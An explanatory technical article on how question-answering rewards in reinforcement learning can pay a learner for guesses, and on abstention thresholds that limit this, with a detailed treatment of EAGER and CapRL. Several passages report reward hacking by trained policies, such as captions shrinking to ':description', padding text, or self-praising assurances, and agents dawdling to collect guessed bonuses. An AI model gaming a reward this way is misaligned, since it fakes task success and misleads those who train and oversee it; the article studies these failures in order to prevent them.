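# Abstention thresholds in question-answering rewards: stopping a learner from being paid for guesses

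## How a question-answering reward works, and how guesses earn it

A question-answering reward scores an AI model's work during training. A second model reads the work and answers a question about it, and the training program rewards the first model if the answer matches a stored one. Researchers use this method when good work can take many forms and no simple program can grade it. For instance, a company's annual report can be summarized in many acceptable ways, but the question of how many people the company employs has one right answer. The method's weakness is that the second model can answer correctly without any help from the work, and the first model then gets a reward it did not earn. An abstention threshold guards against this by making the second model return "no answer", which earns no reward, when support for an answer falls below a set level.

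### Training by reward

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It attempts a task, such as writing a caption or steering a simulated robot through a room. A scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, the *reward*, and an update to the model's internal parameters makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The policy gets no correct attempts to copy. Training therefore strengthens whatever raised the reward, including behavior the designers never meant to encourage.

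Many tasks give a reward only at the end. A simulated robot told to put a red ball next to a blue box may fail thousands of times before it succeeds once, and until then every attempt scores zero, which gives it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for partial progress, such as picking up the right ball. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) adds shaping rewards for a related reason. Its policy reads a long document in pieces and keeps a short running summary, and a score at the end of the document does little to show which of the many revisions to that summary kept or lost the fact that mattered.

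Another common device is to compare several attempts at the same task, because tasks differ in difficulty and a reward of 0.6 means little by itself. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, train a model to describe time series (sequences of measurements, such as a river's daily flow) in words, and they sample a group of captions for each series. Each caption then receives credit equal to its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

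credit of attempt *i* = *r_i* − (sum of the other rewards) / (*G* − 1)

where *G* is the number of attempts in the group. A caption that earns 0.6 while the others average 0.4 has a credit of +0.2 and becomes more probable. The same 0.6 among captions that average 0.9 gives −0.3, and the caption becomes less probable. Under this scheme a payment that every attempt receives alike cancels out, while a payment that only some attempts receive has its full effect.

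*Reward hacking* means raising a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, encountered it when they trained captioning models using other models that graded the captions directly. One grader was biased towards brevity, and the policy's captions shrank to just ":description". Another favoured length, and the policy produced long passages only loosely connected with the picture. Zhang and colleagues saw a policy fill much of a caption with assurances that the caption was precise and complete. These graders rated quality without checking a definite fact. Question-answering rewards are appealing largely because they use a right-or-wrong test instead, which leaves less room for this kind of exploitation. A policy can still pad its text to raise the chance that an answer appears somewhere in it, so Yang and colleagues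 also penalise very long captions in their question-answering scheme.

### From question to payment

Each round of training starts with a question and a known answer. A person or a model derived both from the source, which may be the original article, the picture, or the instruction to the agent. Errors can enter at this point. When Zhang and colleagues had a vision-language model write questions about time series, only 28% of the questions passed a check of the model's answers against the raw values.

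The policy then attempts the task and produces the *evidence*, which may be a summary, a caption, or a record of actions and observations. A separate model, the *answerer*, receives the question and the evidence but not the source. Its parameters usually stay fixed while the policy trains, so that the scoring standard does not change. The program compares the answerer's reply with the expected answer and gives a reward, commonly 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Over many rounds, the policy learns to produce evidence that lets the answerer reply correctly. The designers hope that such evidence is also good work.

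*Less Is More* (2025), a work on compressing retrieved documents, has a fixed language model answer a question using the policy's summary, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one. In *EAGER*, Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022) train agents to follow instructions by hiding one word of the instruction and rewarding the agent when a question-answering model can supply that word from the record of what the agent saw and did. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) test image captions by asking questions of a language model that cannot see the image. If the question is what colour a frisbee is, the model can answer if the caption mentions a red frisbee.

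One precursor of these rewards is *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021), a method for evaluating summaries. It generated questions from a document and tested whether a model could answer them from the summary alone. Because a summary may not contain the answer, the model had a special output meaning "unanswerable". For each question, the summary's coverage score was 1 minus the probability of that output, and more important questions received more weight. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which covers summaries written in response to a user's query in less-resourced languages, still describes the measure this way.

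Scialom and colleagues also pointed out that this coverage score measures only whether the model finds a question answerable, so a summary that leads the model to a false answer can still score well. A training reward normally prevents this by requiring the right answer. But a model can be right by accident, and rewarding it for that changes the policy, while the same accident in evaluation only makes a reported score wrong.

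### Luck, elimination and hints

Without support from the evidence, an answerer can still reach the expected answer by luck, by elimination, or by using general knowledge and hints in the question's wording.

In the simplest case, an answerer with nothing to go on picks an option and is correct by luck. Language models may also prefer an option because of its position in the list, and a model with this preference scores whenever the correct answer happens to be in that position. Yang and colleagues shuffle the options before every query for this reason.

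*Elimination* means reaching the right answer by ruling out the alternatives, without evidence that anyone did the task. For example, an instruction might say to pick up a red box, with the colour hidden from the answerer, in a room where the only box is red. Any model that can see the room can supply the missing word. The agent's record includes the view of the room, so the answerer's reasoning is valid, but it doesn't depend on anything the agent did.

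Zhang and colleagues measured how well an answerer can do by elimination. Their answerer reads a caption and picks the series it describes from four candidates, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When they made the wrong candidates by shuffling, reversing, or cutting and pasting the true series, the answerer identified the true one 72.5% of the time without reading the caption. Tampered series are apparently easy to recognise, so the answerer can rule them out and choose the one that remains. With candidates like these, a blank caption would have earned nearly three quarters of the full reward.

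A learner can guess answers from hints outside the evidence, such as general knowledge or the wording of the question. In most countries, a question about the colour of a fire engine in a photograph can be answered without seeing the photograph, and a question that mentions "the second of the three towers" reveals how many towers there are. Xing and colleagues name both kinds of hint as risks for their reward. General knowledge is a particular worry with published text, since a large language model may have been trained on the source. Jeong and colleagues, whose questions concern scientific papers, chose recent papers to reduce this risk and tested their summaries on 338 papers published after the cut-off. A reward for exact match, such as the one in *Less Is More*, is the same whether the model found the answer in the summary or already knew it.

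An answerer can also combine these routes. If it rules out four of six colours and picks at random between the other two, it will be right half the time, partly through elimination and partly through luck. The distinction is still useful because the two routes have different remedies. Better wrong options make elimination harder but don't reduce lucky guesses, while requiring high confidence mainly reduces lucky guesses and does little about elimination, as explained below.

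### Why the most probable answer is not enough

An answerer that works from a closed list assigns a probability to each option, and the probabilities add up to 1. Some option therefore ranks first, or ties for first, even when there is no evidence. Given six colours and an empty record, the answerer might put 0.18 on blue and a little less on each of the others. A program that takes the most probable answer then receives "blue", just as it would if the probability were 0.99, because selecting the answer discards the probability that would have revealed the guess.

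With *k* equally likely options, a guess is right 1/*k* of the time: one time in four for the usual multiple-choice question, one in six for the colours. That may look tolerable as background noise. It becomes less so when the answerer has several tries, as in the scheme of Carta and colleagues, where a question stays open and the answerer returns to it after every step until it is right. The chance of at least one right answer in ten independent guesses among six colours is

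1 − (5/6)^10 ≈ 0.84

and four guesses already bring it to 0.52. If the answerer had to name a colour every time, an agent that spent ten steps turning on the spot would collect the payment in roughly five episodes out of six. Dawdling would be a reasonable strategy.

The figure of 0.84 assumes that the answerer's replies change independently from one query to the next, as they might if the program drew each reply at random from the answerer's probabilities. A deterministic answerer always returns the same reply to the same input. If it starts with blue and its input doesn't change, it still answers blue at the tenth step, so it is right in one episode in six however long the agent waits. An input that includes the agent's record is an intermediate case. The record grows with each step, so even a deterministic answerer may change its reply, though much less independently than random draws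 would.

The effect of extra guesses also depends on how the program calculates the reward. They raise the expected reward if the program rewards the first right answer. If it instead averages the reward over many questions, as the captioning schemes do, extra independent guesses leave the expected reward at 1/*k* and only reduce its spread. With four options per question, the standard deviation of a guesser's reward is about 0.43 for one question and about 0.11 for the average over sixteen independent questions.

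Scatter matters when training compares attempts with each other. Suppose the policy produces eight worthless captions of one picture, and the answerer guesses once for each on a question with four options. On average two guesses succeed. If exactly two do, the formula above gives each lucky caption a credit of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each of the other six a credit of −2/7, or about −0.29. The update then makes two captions more probable although they are no better than the rest. The chance that all eight guesses fail is 0.75^8, or about 0.10, so at least one worthless caption gets positive credit in roughly nine groups out of ten. If a hint gives away the answer for every caption, all eight earn 1, all credits are zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

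Designers cannot count on an off-the-shelf language model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) traces part of the problem to how developers test models. On the multiple-choice benchmarks it examines, abstaining earns no credit, so even a model with no relevant knowledge has a higher expected score if it guesses at random. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that an off-the-shelf language model answers confidently when the context doesn't contain the answer.

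A different scoring rule changes the incentive. Jeong and colleagues offer the answerer four options and a fifth, "insufficient information". A correct choice scores +1, the fifth option scores 0, and a wrong choice scores −1/3, so that a blind guess earns

(1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × −1/3) = 0

on average, no more than abstention. Their answerer made heavy use of the exit. It abstained on 68.1% of questions when it read summaries from a model without special training, and on 32.0% when the summaries came from the trained policy. Their published averages imply that it was right about 98% of the time when it did commit itself. This is encouraging, although the questions required the combination of facts from several parts of a paper, which probably left less scope for elimination than a room with one box in it. The rule also removes only the average profit from blind guessing. An answerer that can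 exclude a single wrong option already expects to gain 1/9 of a point by guessing among the remaining three.

### Confidence and support

The obvious fix is to have the answerer abstain when the probability of its winning answer is low. A cut-off of 0.8 would exclude "blue", at 0.18, and nearly all of the lucky guesses described above, provided that the answerer assigns low probabilities when it doesn't know the answer. Luo and colleagues' finding is a reason not to assume this.

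A cut-off on confidence stops lucky guesses, but it still rewards answers reached by elimination, even when the answerer is well calibrated. In the room with the single red box, the answerer may justifiably put 0.97 on "red" before the agent has moved, and any workable cut-off accepts that answer. Confidence here is the probability an answerer attaches to its reply, and it draws on everything available, including the wording of the question, the contents of the room and general knowledge of the world. For the purpose of a reward, an answer has *support* when it follows from what the policy did or wrote. At the first step, "red" has high confidence but no support.

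Jeong and colleagues met the same difficulty with summaries. If the reward is the log-probability of the expected answer given the summary, then easy questions score well even when the summary is uninformative, and hard questions score badly even when it is thorough. Their remedy is to have a scoring model compute the log-probability twice, once with the summary and once with a placeholder in its place, and to reward the difference:

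log *q*(answer | summary) − log *q*(answer | no summary)

In the box example, with the first view of the room as the baseline, the difference works as intended up to a point. It removes confidence that the agent did nothing to produce. In a room with six boxes of six colours, a record that shows the agent lifting the red one might raise the probability of "red" from 1/6 to 0.99, a difference of 1.78 in natural logarithms. In the room with one red box, the same record raises it from 0.97 to 0.99, a difference of 0.02.

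Unfortunately, the agent's success also goes unrewarded. Once the agent has lifted the only box, it has done what the instruction required, and the answer "red" now has support. But the difference is still 0.02, so a cut-off that withholds the reward before the lift will also withhold it afterwards. The colour was almost certain all along, so its probability alone cannot show whether anything happened. The answerer would have to hold back "red" until the record shows a box leaving the floor. Carta and colleagues train their answerer towards this behaviour.

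Evidence that supports an answer is also useful only to the extent that it can be trusted. A captioning policy might write "a red frisbee" because frisbees are often red, without having made out the one in the picture. The caption is then a guess, but the answerer finds clear support in it and will not abstain at any threshold. Jeong and colleagues argue that a policy whose reward depends only on the predictability of the expected answer can come to produce plausible text with little connection to what it read. They add a second reward that ties each summary to its source text. In summaries of conversations, the source contradicted 4.27% of claims with this second reward and 6.48% without it. An agent's record is harder to invent because the environment generates the observations, so an answerer that can abstain has more reliable evidence to judge from.

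### Counting the two errors

A model that may abstain can err by answering when it should abstain or by abstaining when it should answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, measures these errors separately by presenting each question in two versions. In one, the right answer is among the options, and abstaining counts as *false abstention*. In the other, another wrong option replaces the right answer, and choosing any option counts as *false commitment*. In a question-answering reward, the right answer is normally among the options, but the evidence for it may be missing. This makes false commitment the more serious error, because an unsupported answer can turn out to be correct and earn a reward.

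For training, what counts is whether the program paid and whether it should have:

| | Evidence supports the expected answer | Evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Program pays the reward** | Earned reward (A) | False reward (B) |
| **Program withholds the reward** | Missed reward (C) | Correct refusal (D) |

A missed reward can arise because the answerer abstained too readily or because it misread good evidence and gave a wrong answer. With the letters standing for numbers of cases, three rates follow:

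- *False reward rate* = B / (B + D), the share of cases without real support in which the program pays anyway.
- *Missed reward rate* = C / (A + C), the share of cases with real support in which the program withholds the reward.
- *Reward precision* = A / (A + B), the share of paid rewards that the policy earned.

An answerer that guesses blindly among four options on every question has a false reward rate of about 25%. A higher abstention threshold generally lowers the false reward rate and raises the missed reward rate.

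Reward precision also depends on how often the policy produces real support, which changes during training. Suppose the false reward rate and the missed reward rate are both 10%. Early on, perhaps 50 attempts in 1,000 contain real support. The program then gives 45 earned rewards and 95 false ones, for a precision of 0.32. Later, when 800 attempts in 1,000 contain real support, the same answerer with the same threshold gives 720 earned rewards and 20 false ones, for a precision of 0.97. An answerer that looks reliable on a competent policy's work may therefore have rewarded mostly guesses earlier in training.

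## A worked system: EAGER and its trained "no answer" response

Shaping rewards matter most early in training, when the largest share of them also goes to guesses. *EAGER*, which Carta and colleagues built for agents that follow instructions, addresses this by training its answerer to reply "no answer". It is an early example with few enough parts that a reader can trace a reward from the wording of an instruction to the agent's final score.

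The setting is BabyAI, a platform of small simulated grid worlds. Rooms of 8 × 8 tiles contain balls, boxes and keys in six colours. Doors connect the rooms, and some are locked. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and receives an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". If it succeeds at step *N* out of a maximum of *H*, its reward is 1 − 0.9*N*/*H*, so finishing sooner gives a larger reward. If it fails, its reward is 0.

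### From a masked word to a bonus

EAGER generates its questions and answers automatically by masking the instruction's nouns and adjectives one at a time. The instruction above gives four questions. One is "put the [?] ball next to the blue box", with "red" as the expected answer, and the others mask "ball", "blue" and "box". "Open the green door" gives two questions, and an instruction that joins two tasks with "before" or "after" can give nine.

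The answerer is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. At every step it reads the question together with all of the agent's observations and actions so far. It then assigns a probability to each word that the question generator can mask, and to one extra reply, "no answer". The program takes the most probable reply. If that reply is the hidden word, the agent earns a bonus of

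λ × (probability of the reply)

where λ is a fixed scale, and the program removes the question from its list. If the reply is "no answer" or a wrong word, the agent earns nothing and the question stays open.

Carta and colleagues weight the bonus by probability because they want a direct record to receive a larger bonus than a roundabout one, and the answerer should be less sure about the roundabout one. The weighting also shrinks the bonus for a lucky guess. In the single-room version of the put-next task, λ is 2.4, so a correct "red" receives a bonus of 2.28 at a probability of 0.95 and 0.72 at 0.30.

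Removing answered questions stops the agent from collecting the same bonus at every later step, but it also means that an early guess uses up the bonus meant for real progress. Suppose that at step 3 the answerer assigns a probability of 0.30 to "red", 0.25 to "no answer" and the rest to other colours. Because "red" is the most probable answer, the agent receives 0.72 for whatever it was doing, and the question is removed. When the agent finally lifts the red ball at step 12, it can no longer receive the 2.28 it should have earned.

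### Training the answerer to abstain

Carta and colleagues trained the answerer on examples from a scripted bot that comes with BabyAI. The bot generated 7,500 successful trajectories (complete records of observations and actions) for each of four tasks: opening a door, picking up an object, putting one object next to another, and doing two such tasks in sequence. Each trajectory is paired with the questions made from its instruction, and the answerer learns to predict the hidden words.

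If trained on these examples alone, the answerer would never see a question that has no answer, and it could do well using only the wording of the questions. For instance, BabyAI's "open" instructions all concern doors, so the answer to "open the green [?]" is obvious before the agent moves.

Carta and colleagues therefore add mismatched pairs. For each new trajectory, the program picks one of the last three instructions it used. If that instruction differs from the trajectory's own, the program makes questions from it, attaches them to the trajectory and labels them "no answer". Suppose the trajectory shows the agent putting a red box next to a blue ball, and a question from the other instruction is "put the red [?] next to the blue key". "Box" fits the first half, but the agent never went near a blue key, so the right reply is "no answer".

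The program keeps only some of these questions, and the chance of keeping one depends on how similar the two instructions are:

P(keep) = 0.325 / (1 + exp(6.75 − 3*n*)) + 0.095

Here *n* is the number of words the two instructions share. Carta and colleagues don't specify which words count, but *n* presumably covers only nouns and adjectives. Any two put-next instructions share "put", "the", "next" and "to", so if those words counted, the formula would treat nearly all such pairs alike. For a trajectory whose own instruction is "put the red ball next to the blue box", it works out as follows:

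| Shared words (*n*) | Example of a borrowed instruction | Chance of keeping each question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | put the green key next to the grey key | 0.10 |
| 1 | put the green ball next to the grey key | 0.10 |
| 2 | put the red ball next to the grey key | 0.20 |
| 3 | put the red ball next to the blue key | 0.39 |
| 4 | put the blue ball next to the red box | 0.42 |

Near matches matter most because the answerer has to work out which ball the agent moved and where it put it. If the borrowed question is about a green key and the agent never touched anything green, the answerer can learn to abstain simply because the question and the record have nothing in common. That lesson is of little use when the answers determine rewards, because every question then comes from the agent's own instruction and names objects that are in the room.

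Random selection produces few near matches. Six colours and three kinds of object give 18 × 17 = 306 possible put-next instructions, and only about 13% of random pairs share three or four of the four content words. With the formula, such pairs make up about 29% of the questions kept.

EAGER builds on *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), which had already used mismatched examples. *ELLA* rewards an agent for completing simpler subtasks, such as "go to the red ball", on the way to a harder goal. To train the classifier that recognises a completed subtask, *ELLA* paired each final observation with 35 mismatched instructions.

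*CaRT* (2025), which trains language-model agents to recognise when they have gathered enough information, makes near misses more carefully. It starts from conversations in which the last question raised another model's success rate at the task by at least 0.5. It then tries replacements for that question until the success rate, measured over 50 attempts, falls below 0.3. This checks that the necessary information is missing, whereas EAGER only infers it from a difference between two instructions.

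That inference sometimes fails. For example, a trajectory in which the agent opens a green door might be paired with the borrowed instruction "open the red door". Masking the colour gives "open the [?] door", the same question that the trajectory's own instruction produces. The answerer then sees the same record and question twice, once labelled "green" and once labelled "no answer". Carta and colleagues describe no filter for such pairs. At a keep probability of about 0.10, the contradiction does little harm because "green" is the label at least ten times as often. It would do more harm in a training set with many more negative examples.

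### The share of negative examples as a threshold

EAGER has no numeric cut-off. The answerer abstains only when "no answer" has a higher probability than every word, and how often that happens depends partly on how many "no answer" examples it saw in training. For a well-calibrated answerer choosing between "red" and "no answer",

odds of "red" = (evidence ratio) × (number of "red" examples / number of "no answer" examples)

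The last factor is the *prior odds*, the odds of "red" before the answerer looks at the record. Suppose the evidence ratio is 3, meaning that such a record is three times as common among real "red" examples as among mismatched ones. With equal numbers of "red" and "no answer" examples, the odds are 3 to 1, "red" has a probability of 0.75, and the agent gets its bonus. With four "no answer" examples for every "red" one, the same record gives odds of 3 to 4 and a probability of 0.43, so the answerer abstains.

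Increasing the number of negative examples thus has the same effect as raising a cut-off. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule for two classes. To make a classifier that decides at probability *p*₀ behave as if it decided at *p*\*, multiply the number of negative training examples by

[*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀]

A two-way vote uses a cut-off of *p*₀ = 0.5, so the second factor is 1. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 then requires four times as many negative examples, and raising it to 0.9 requires nine times as many.

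Carta and colleagues chose the constants in their keep formula by trial, so that "no answer" would label about as many questions as other words do. A rough calculation suggests that they meant each other word individually. With 306 equally likely put-next instructions, the formula keeps about 18% of borrowed questions. For every 100 real questions about a colour, the training set has about 18 questions labelled "no answer" and about 17 for each of the six colours. For every 100 about a noun, it has about 18 labelled "no answer" and about 33 for each noun. "No answer" is therefore about as common as any one colour and much less common than any one noun, so the implied threshold is fairly low.

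This threshold is also odd because probability can be split among several answers, letting one win with a low probability. If "blue" has a probability of 0.30, "red" and "green" have 0.25 each and "no answer" has 0.20, "blue" wins. In such cases, the only protection against rewarding a guess in full is the weighting of the bonus, which here reduces it to 0.30 of the maximum.

Elkan's rule assumes that only the number of negative examples changes, not their mix. Doubling both 0.325 and 0.095 in the keep formula would meet this condition. Doubling 0.325 alone would mostly add near matches, making the answerer more cautious about records that almost fit the question than about those that plainly don't.

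More recent language models show the same trade-off, though they answer users' questions instead of supplying rewards. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model that answers from retrieved documents. Its developers varied the share of negative examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two points. With too few, the model gave plausible but unsupported answers, and above 26% it refused so often that recall dropped sharply. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning without unanswerable examples had the highest recall but almost never abstained. Including a modest share of unanswerable examples balanced recall and abstention better than an equal split of answerable and unanswerable ones.

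*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that a model trained only to answer gave unsupported answers to answerable questions at a rate of 0.248. Training on insufficient evidence reduced this rate to 0.083. The answer-only model still had the highest raw accuracy, as one would expect if unsupported answers are sometimes right.

However, a model that abstains more often may also withhold good answers. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that adding one unanswerable example to the prompt caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. If the models had been dropping their weakest answers, their earlier answers to those questions should have been clearly worse than the rest, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.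 Of the lost answers, 76% had scored at least 0.5 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. An example in a prompt is a weaker intervention than thousands of training pairs, but the result is a reason to check which answers a model gives up as well as how many.

For the learning methods he studied, which did not include transformers, Elkan recommended training without adjusting the training set and then applying a cut-off to the resulting probabilities. This would also have made EAGER's threshold easier to adjust, since changing it now requires retraining the answerer.

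### Two limits on the damage

EAGER also limits what a false reward can do, using two rules from ELLA that work however inaccurate the answerer is.

Under the first rule, the program takes back all the bonuses at the end of a successful episode. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by a factor γ = 0.99 per step, so the program has to subtract a little more than it paid:

final reward = *r_N* − sum over bonuses of γ^(*t*−*N*) × (bonus paid at step *t*)

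A bonus of 2 at step 10 is offset by a deduction of 2 × 0.99^(−30) ≈ 2.70 at step 40. The two amounts are equal when discounted to the start of the episode, so a successful agent gets the same return as it would from the environment's reward alone and can't gain by stopping to collect extra bonuses.

Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues explain that subtracting these too would leave every failure with a total reward of zero, so a beginner, which nearly always fails, would lose much of the guidance that shaping provides. False rewards therefore have their effect in failed episodes. Carta and colleagues' pseudocode differs from their description because it subtracts the bonuses at the end of every episode, including failed ones. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the description.

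The second rule keeps λ small enough that failure can't earn more than success. With *k* questions, a failed episode collects at most λ*k*, since no probability exceeds 1. The least valuable success comes at the last permitted step, *H*, and is worth γ^*H* × *r_H* after discounting. The condition is therefore

λ < γ^*H* × *r_H* / *k*

Mirchandani and colleagues proved that, under these two rules, the best policy with the bonuses is also the best policy without them, at least from states in which the agent can still complete the task.

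In practice this bound is very strict. BabyAI experiments multiply the environment's reward by 20, so for the single-room put-next task, with *H* = 128 and four questions, a success at the last step earns a reward of 2 and λ must stay below about 0.14. Carta and colleagues assumed instead that a trained agent needs at most 40 steps. A success at step 40 earns 14.4, or 9.6 after discounting, which gives the λ of 2.4 that they used, about 17 times the strict limit. Mirchandani and colleagues recommend relaxing the bound like this because larger bonuses can speed up learning.

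The relaxed bound prevents a failed run from outscoring the best policy, but a failed run can still outscore a slower success. An agent that collects all four bonuses at step 20, each at full probability, and then fails has a discounted total of 7.9, while an agent that succeeds at step 60 has 6.3. The first case is possible if the answerer guesses. It should hardly ever arise with a reliable answerer, because the record can't fully support "blue" and "box" until the ball is next to the blue box, and at that point the agent has succeeded.

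The subtraction seems necessary. When Carta and colleagues left it out on the single-room put-next task, the agent learned faster at first, because it kept more reward, but then got stuck with a worse policy.

### What the experiments found

The agents trained on four tasks: putting objects together in one room and in two rooms, unlocking a door, and the two-task sequences. Carta and colleagues ran each experiment with four random seeds and compared EAGER with ELLA, RIDE (a method that rewards an agent for actions that change its surroundings) and the same learning algorithm without shaping. They report that EAGER learned about as fast as ELLA or faster on most tasks, with less expert input. ELLA needs 15,000 demonstrations per task, compared with EAGER's 7,500, and an expert to choose the type of subtask.

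On the unlocking task, the final average returns were 0.8903 for EAGER, 0.8765 for ELLA, 0.8761 for RIDE and 0.8747 without shaping. These differences are small. If every episode succeeded, the gap between EAGER and ELLA would mean opening the door after about 16 steps instead of 18. Carta and colleagues report that this gap is statistically significant (*p* = 1.9 × 10⁻³¹), but a value that small can't come from four runs per method with the published standard deviations (0.011 for EAGER and 0.0006 for ELLA). If those deviations measure variation between seeds, the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.09. The original test presumably treated many measurements from the same few runs as independent.

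In the unlocking task, an answerer can also wait too long. An answerer that withheld "green" until the green door opened would have had no effect on training, because opening the door ends the episode and the program takes back the bonus in the same step. Any benefit to training must have come from earlier replies, perhaps when the agent picked up the green key.

Carta and colleagues tested abstention on the put-next task by removing the "no answer" reply. They also tried replacing the probability-weighted bonus with a fixed one, and making both changes together. The "no answer" reply and the weighted bonus each independently made learning faster. They published this result only as learning curves, so the size of the benefit is hard to state.

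An experiment on the answerer's accuracy gives stronger evidence for abstention. Carta and colleagues saved copies of the answerer at different stages of its training and used each copy to train an agent on the single-room put-next task. The agents' learning curves were similar for all answerers that got more than 56% of test questions right. Less accurate answerers gave worse results, yet they supplied the expected word more often at the start of agent training. They spread probability more evenly over the possible replies and were often right by chance. The better answerers replied "no answer" and gave no reward, and their agents learned faster, so frequent rewards early in training may indicate a worse answerer.

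The 56% accuracy of EAGER's answerer isn't directly comparable with the 66% accuracy of ELLA's subtask classifier, which produced such noisy bonuses that learning broke down. ELLA's classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on a balanced test, where guessing gets 50%, while EAGER's answerer chooses among about eleven replies (six colours, four nouns and "no answer"). EAGER may also tolerate more errors because many of them are abstentions or wrong words, neither of which produces a reward. Carta and colleagues tested this tolerance on only one of the easier tasks.

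Training a good answerer takes far fewer demonstrations than training an agent by imitation. An agent trained to copy the same 7,500 put-next demonstrations completed no goals, and earlier work had needed at least 244,000 demonstrations for that task. On the sequence task, the answerer also coped with instructions missing from its training data, answering 67% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for instructions it had seen.

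### Too much abstention at the start

The two-task sequences have more than 1.5 million possible instructions, and early in training an agent's record is long, noisy and spread over several rooms. Carta and colleagues found that the answerer replied "no answer" to too many of these records, so agents received few bonuses and learned slowly. ELLA led for roughly the first 150 million steps. EAGER then overtook it, the two were about level between 350 million and 650 million steps, and after that EAGER pulled ahead as its agents began to succeed at the harder sequences.

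This delay arose because the answerer abstained on records that looked unfamiliar. It had learned from a competent bot's direct routes, and a beginner's wandering resembled none of them, even when the agent had done something relevant. The proportions of the training set don't explain the delay. Only about one put-next example in seven has a borrowed question, whereas almost every question about a beginner's record lacks support, so those proportions alone should have made the answerer abstain too rarely.

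The remedy was to add random actions to the demonstrations. At each step, the program had probability *p* of replacing the bot's action with a random one, and it discarded any trajectory in which the bot then failed. It chose *p* separately for each trajectory: 0 in 45% of cases, 0.1 in 35%, 0.4 in 10% and 0.8 in 10%. Agents learned faster with an answerer trained on these trajectories, both on the put-next task and on the sequences. The noise teaches the answerer that a trajectory containing random actions can still support an answer. Using fewer negative examples would also have made the answerer abstain less, but it would have guessed more often too.

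Even with the noise, every training example is a complete and successful trajectory. The answerer is never trained on just the first ten steps of an episode, when the agent hasn't done anything yet, with the label "no answer". It has to generalize from mismatched instructions to unfinished tasks, and the training does not guarantee that it will.

To see how the answerer copes with short records, Carta and colleagues counted how many attempts it needed for each masked word over 100 put-next trajectories. They started counting at the first reply other than "no answer":

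| Masked word | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| First adjective (the colour of the object to move) | 4.37 |
| First noun (the object to move) | 2.55 |
| Second adjective (the colour of the target) | 1.69 |
| Second noun (the target) | 1.25 |

They conclude that the answerer is less reliable early in an episode, when it has seen only part of the trajectory, and add that this doesn't seem to harm the agent's learning. But some of the figures could also reflect guessing. Random guessing among six colours takes 3.5 attempts on average if the guesser never repeats itself and 6 if it may, and for three nouns the averages are 2 and 3. Both results for the first object fall within these ranges, as one would expect if the answerer had stopped abstaining and was trying words until one worked. The results for the second object are well below these ranges, which suggests that the answerer was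 using the trajectory by then.

A wrong reply may also accurately describe a wrong action. If the agent picks up a blue ball, then a grey one and finally the red one, an answerer that names each colour in turn needs three attempts without guessing. Trial and error could produce the same averages, which also leave out the abstentions before the first attempt. A separate check of a hundred trajectories found no guesses at the start of an episode, but it doesn't show what happened a few steps later.

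Independent experiments could settle the question, but a limited search found no later work that reuses or tests EAGER's answerer. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), for example, cites EAGER but presents a different reward system. All the results on EAGER's trained abstention therefore come from the group that designed it, and from a simulated world with artificial language.

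## Preparing multiple-choice questions so that guessing pays little

EAGER takes its questions from the wording of each instruction, so Carta and colleagues had to control guessing through the answerer. Designers who write their own questions can act earlier, by discarding those that a model can answer without the evidence. *CapRL*, an image-captioning training method from September 2025, prepares its questions carefully but gives the answerer no way to abstain. *CaptionQA*, an image-captioning benchmark from November 2025, filters its questions more strictly and also lets the answerer reply that information is missing.

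### How CapRL prepares and uses its questions

CapRL's policy starts as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters, and writes several captions for each image. The answerer is a text-only model of similar size. It reads a caption and answers *N* multiple-choice questions drawn from those about the image, and the caption's reward is the share it gets right:

reward = (number of correct answers) / *N*

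Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five questions per image. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then tries each question four times with the image and four times without it, with the options in a new order each time. Xing and colleagues keep a question if accuracy is high with the image and low without it. This left about 75,000 images with at least one question.

The test without the image removes questions that can be answered from the text alone, such as the colour of a fire engine. The test with the image removes many questions that have a wrong stored answer or can't be answered from the picture. It also removes questions that are too hard for a small model. Since the policy starts as that same small model, it trains mostly on things it can already see, and learns from the reward to write them down.

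The program also shuffles the options for every query, so an answerer that always picks the first of four when it knows nothing is right only a quarter of the time. Shuffling can't lower the success rate of blind guessing any further, and it doesn't remove hints in an option's content, because they move with the option.

Averaging over several questions makes the reward steadier. Xing and colleagues varied the number of questions, *N*, and measured how well a language model could answer five sets of benchmark questions from the resulting captions. The untrained policy scored 40.6.

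| Questions drawn per caption (*N*) | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 48.3 |

They blame the weaker result at *N* = 1 on the answerer's preference for certain option positions. But the program shuffles the options at *N* = 1 too, so this preference favours no caption on average. Noise seems a more likely cause, since a single question scores each caption 0 or 1.

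The number of different questions matters even less. With 20,000 images, the score was 48.0 with one question per image and 48.5 with two or three.

### Good results without abstention

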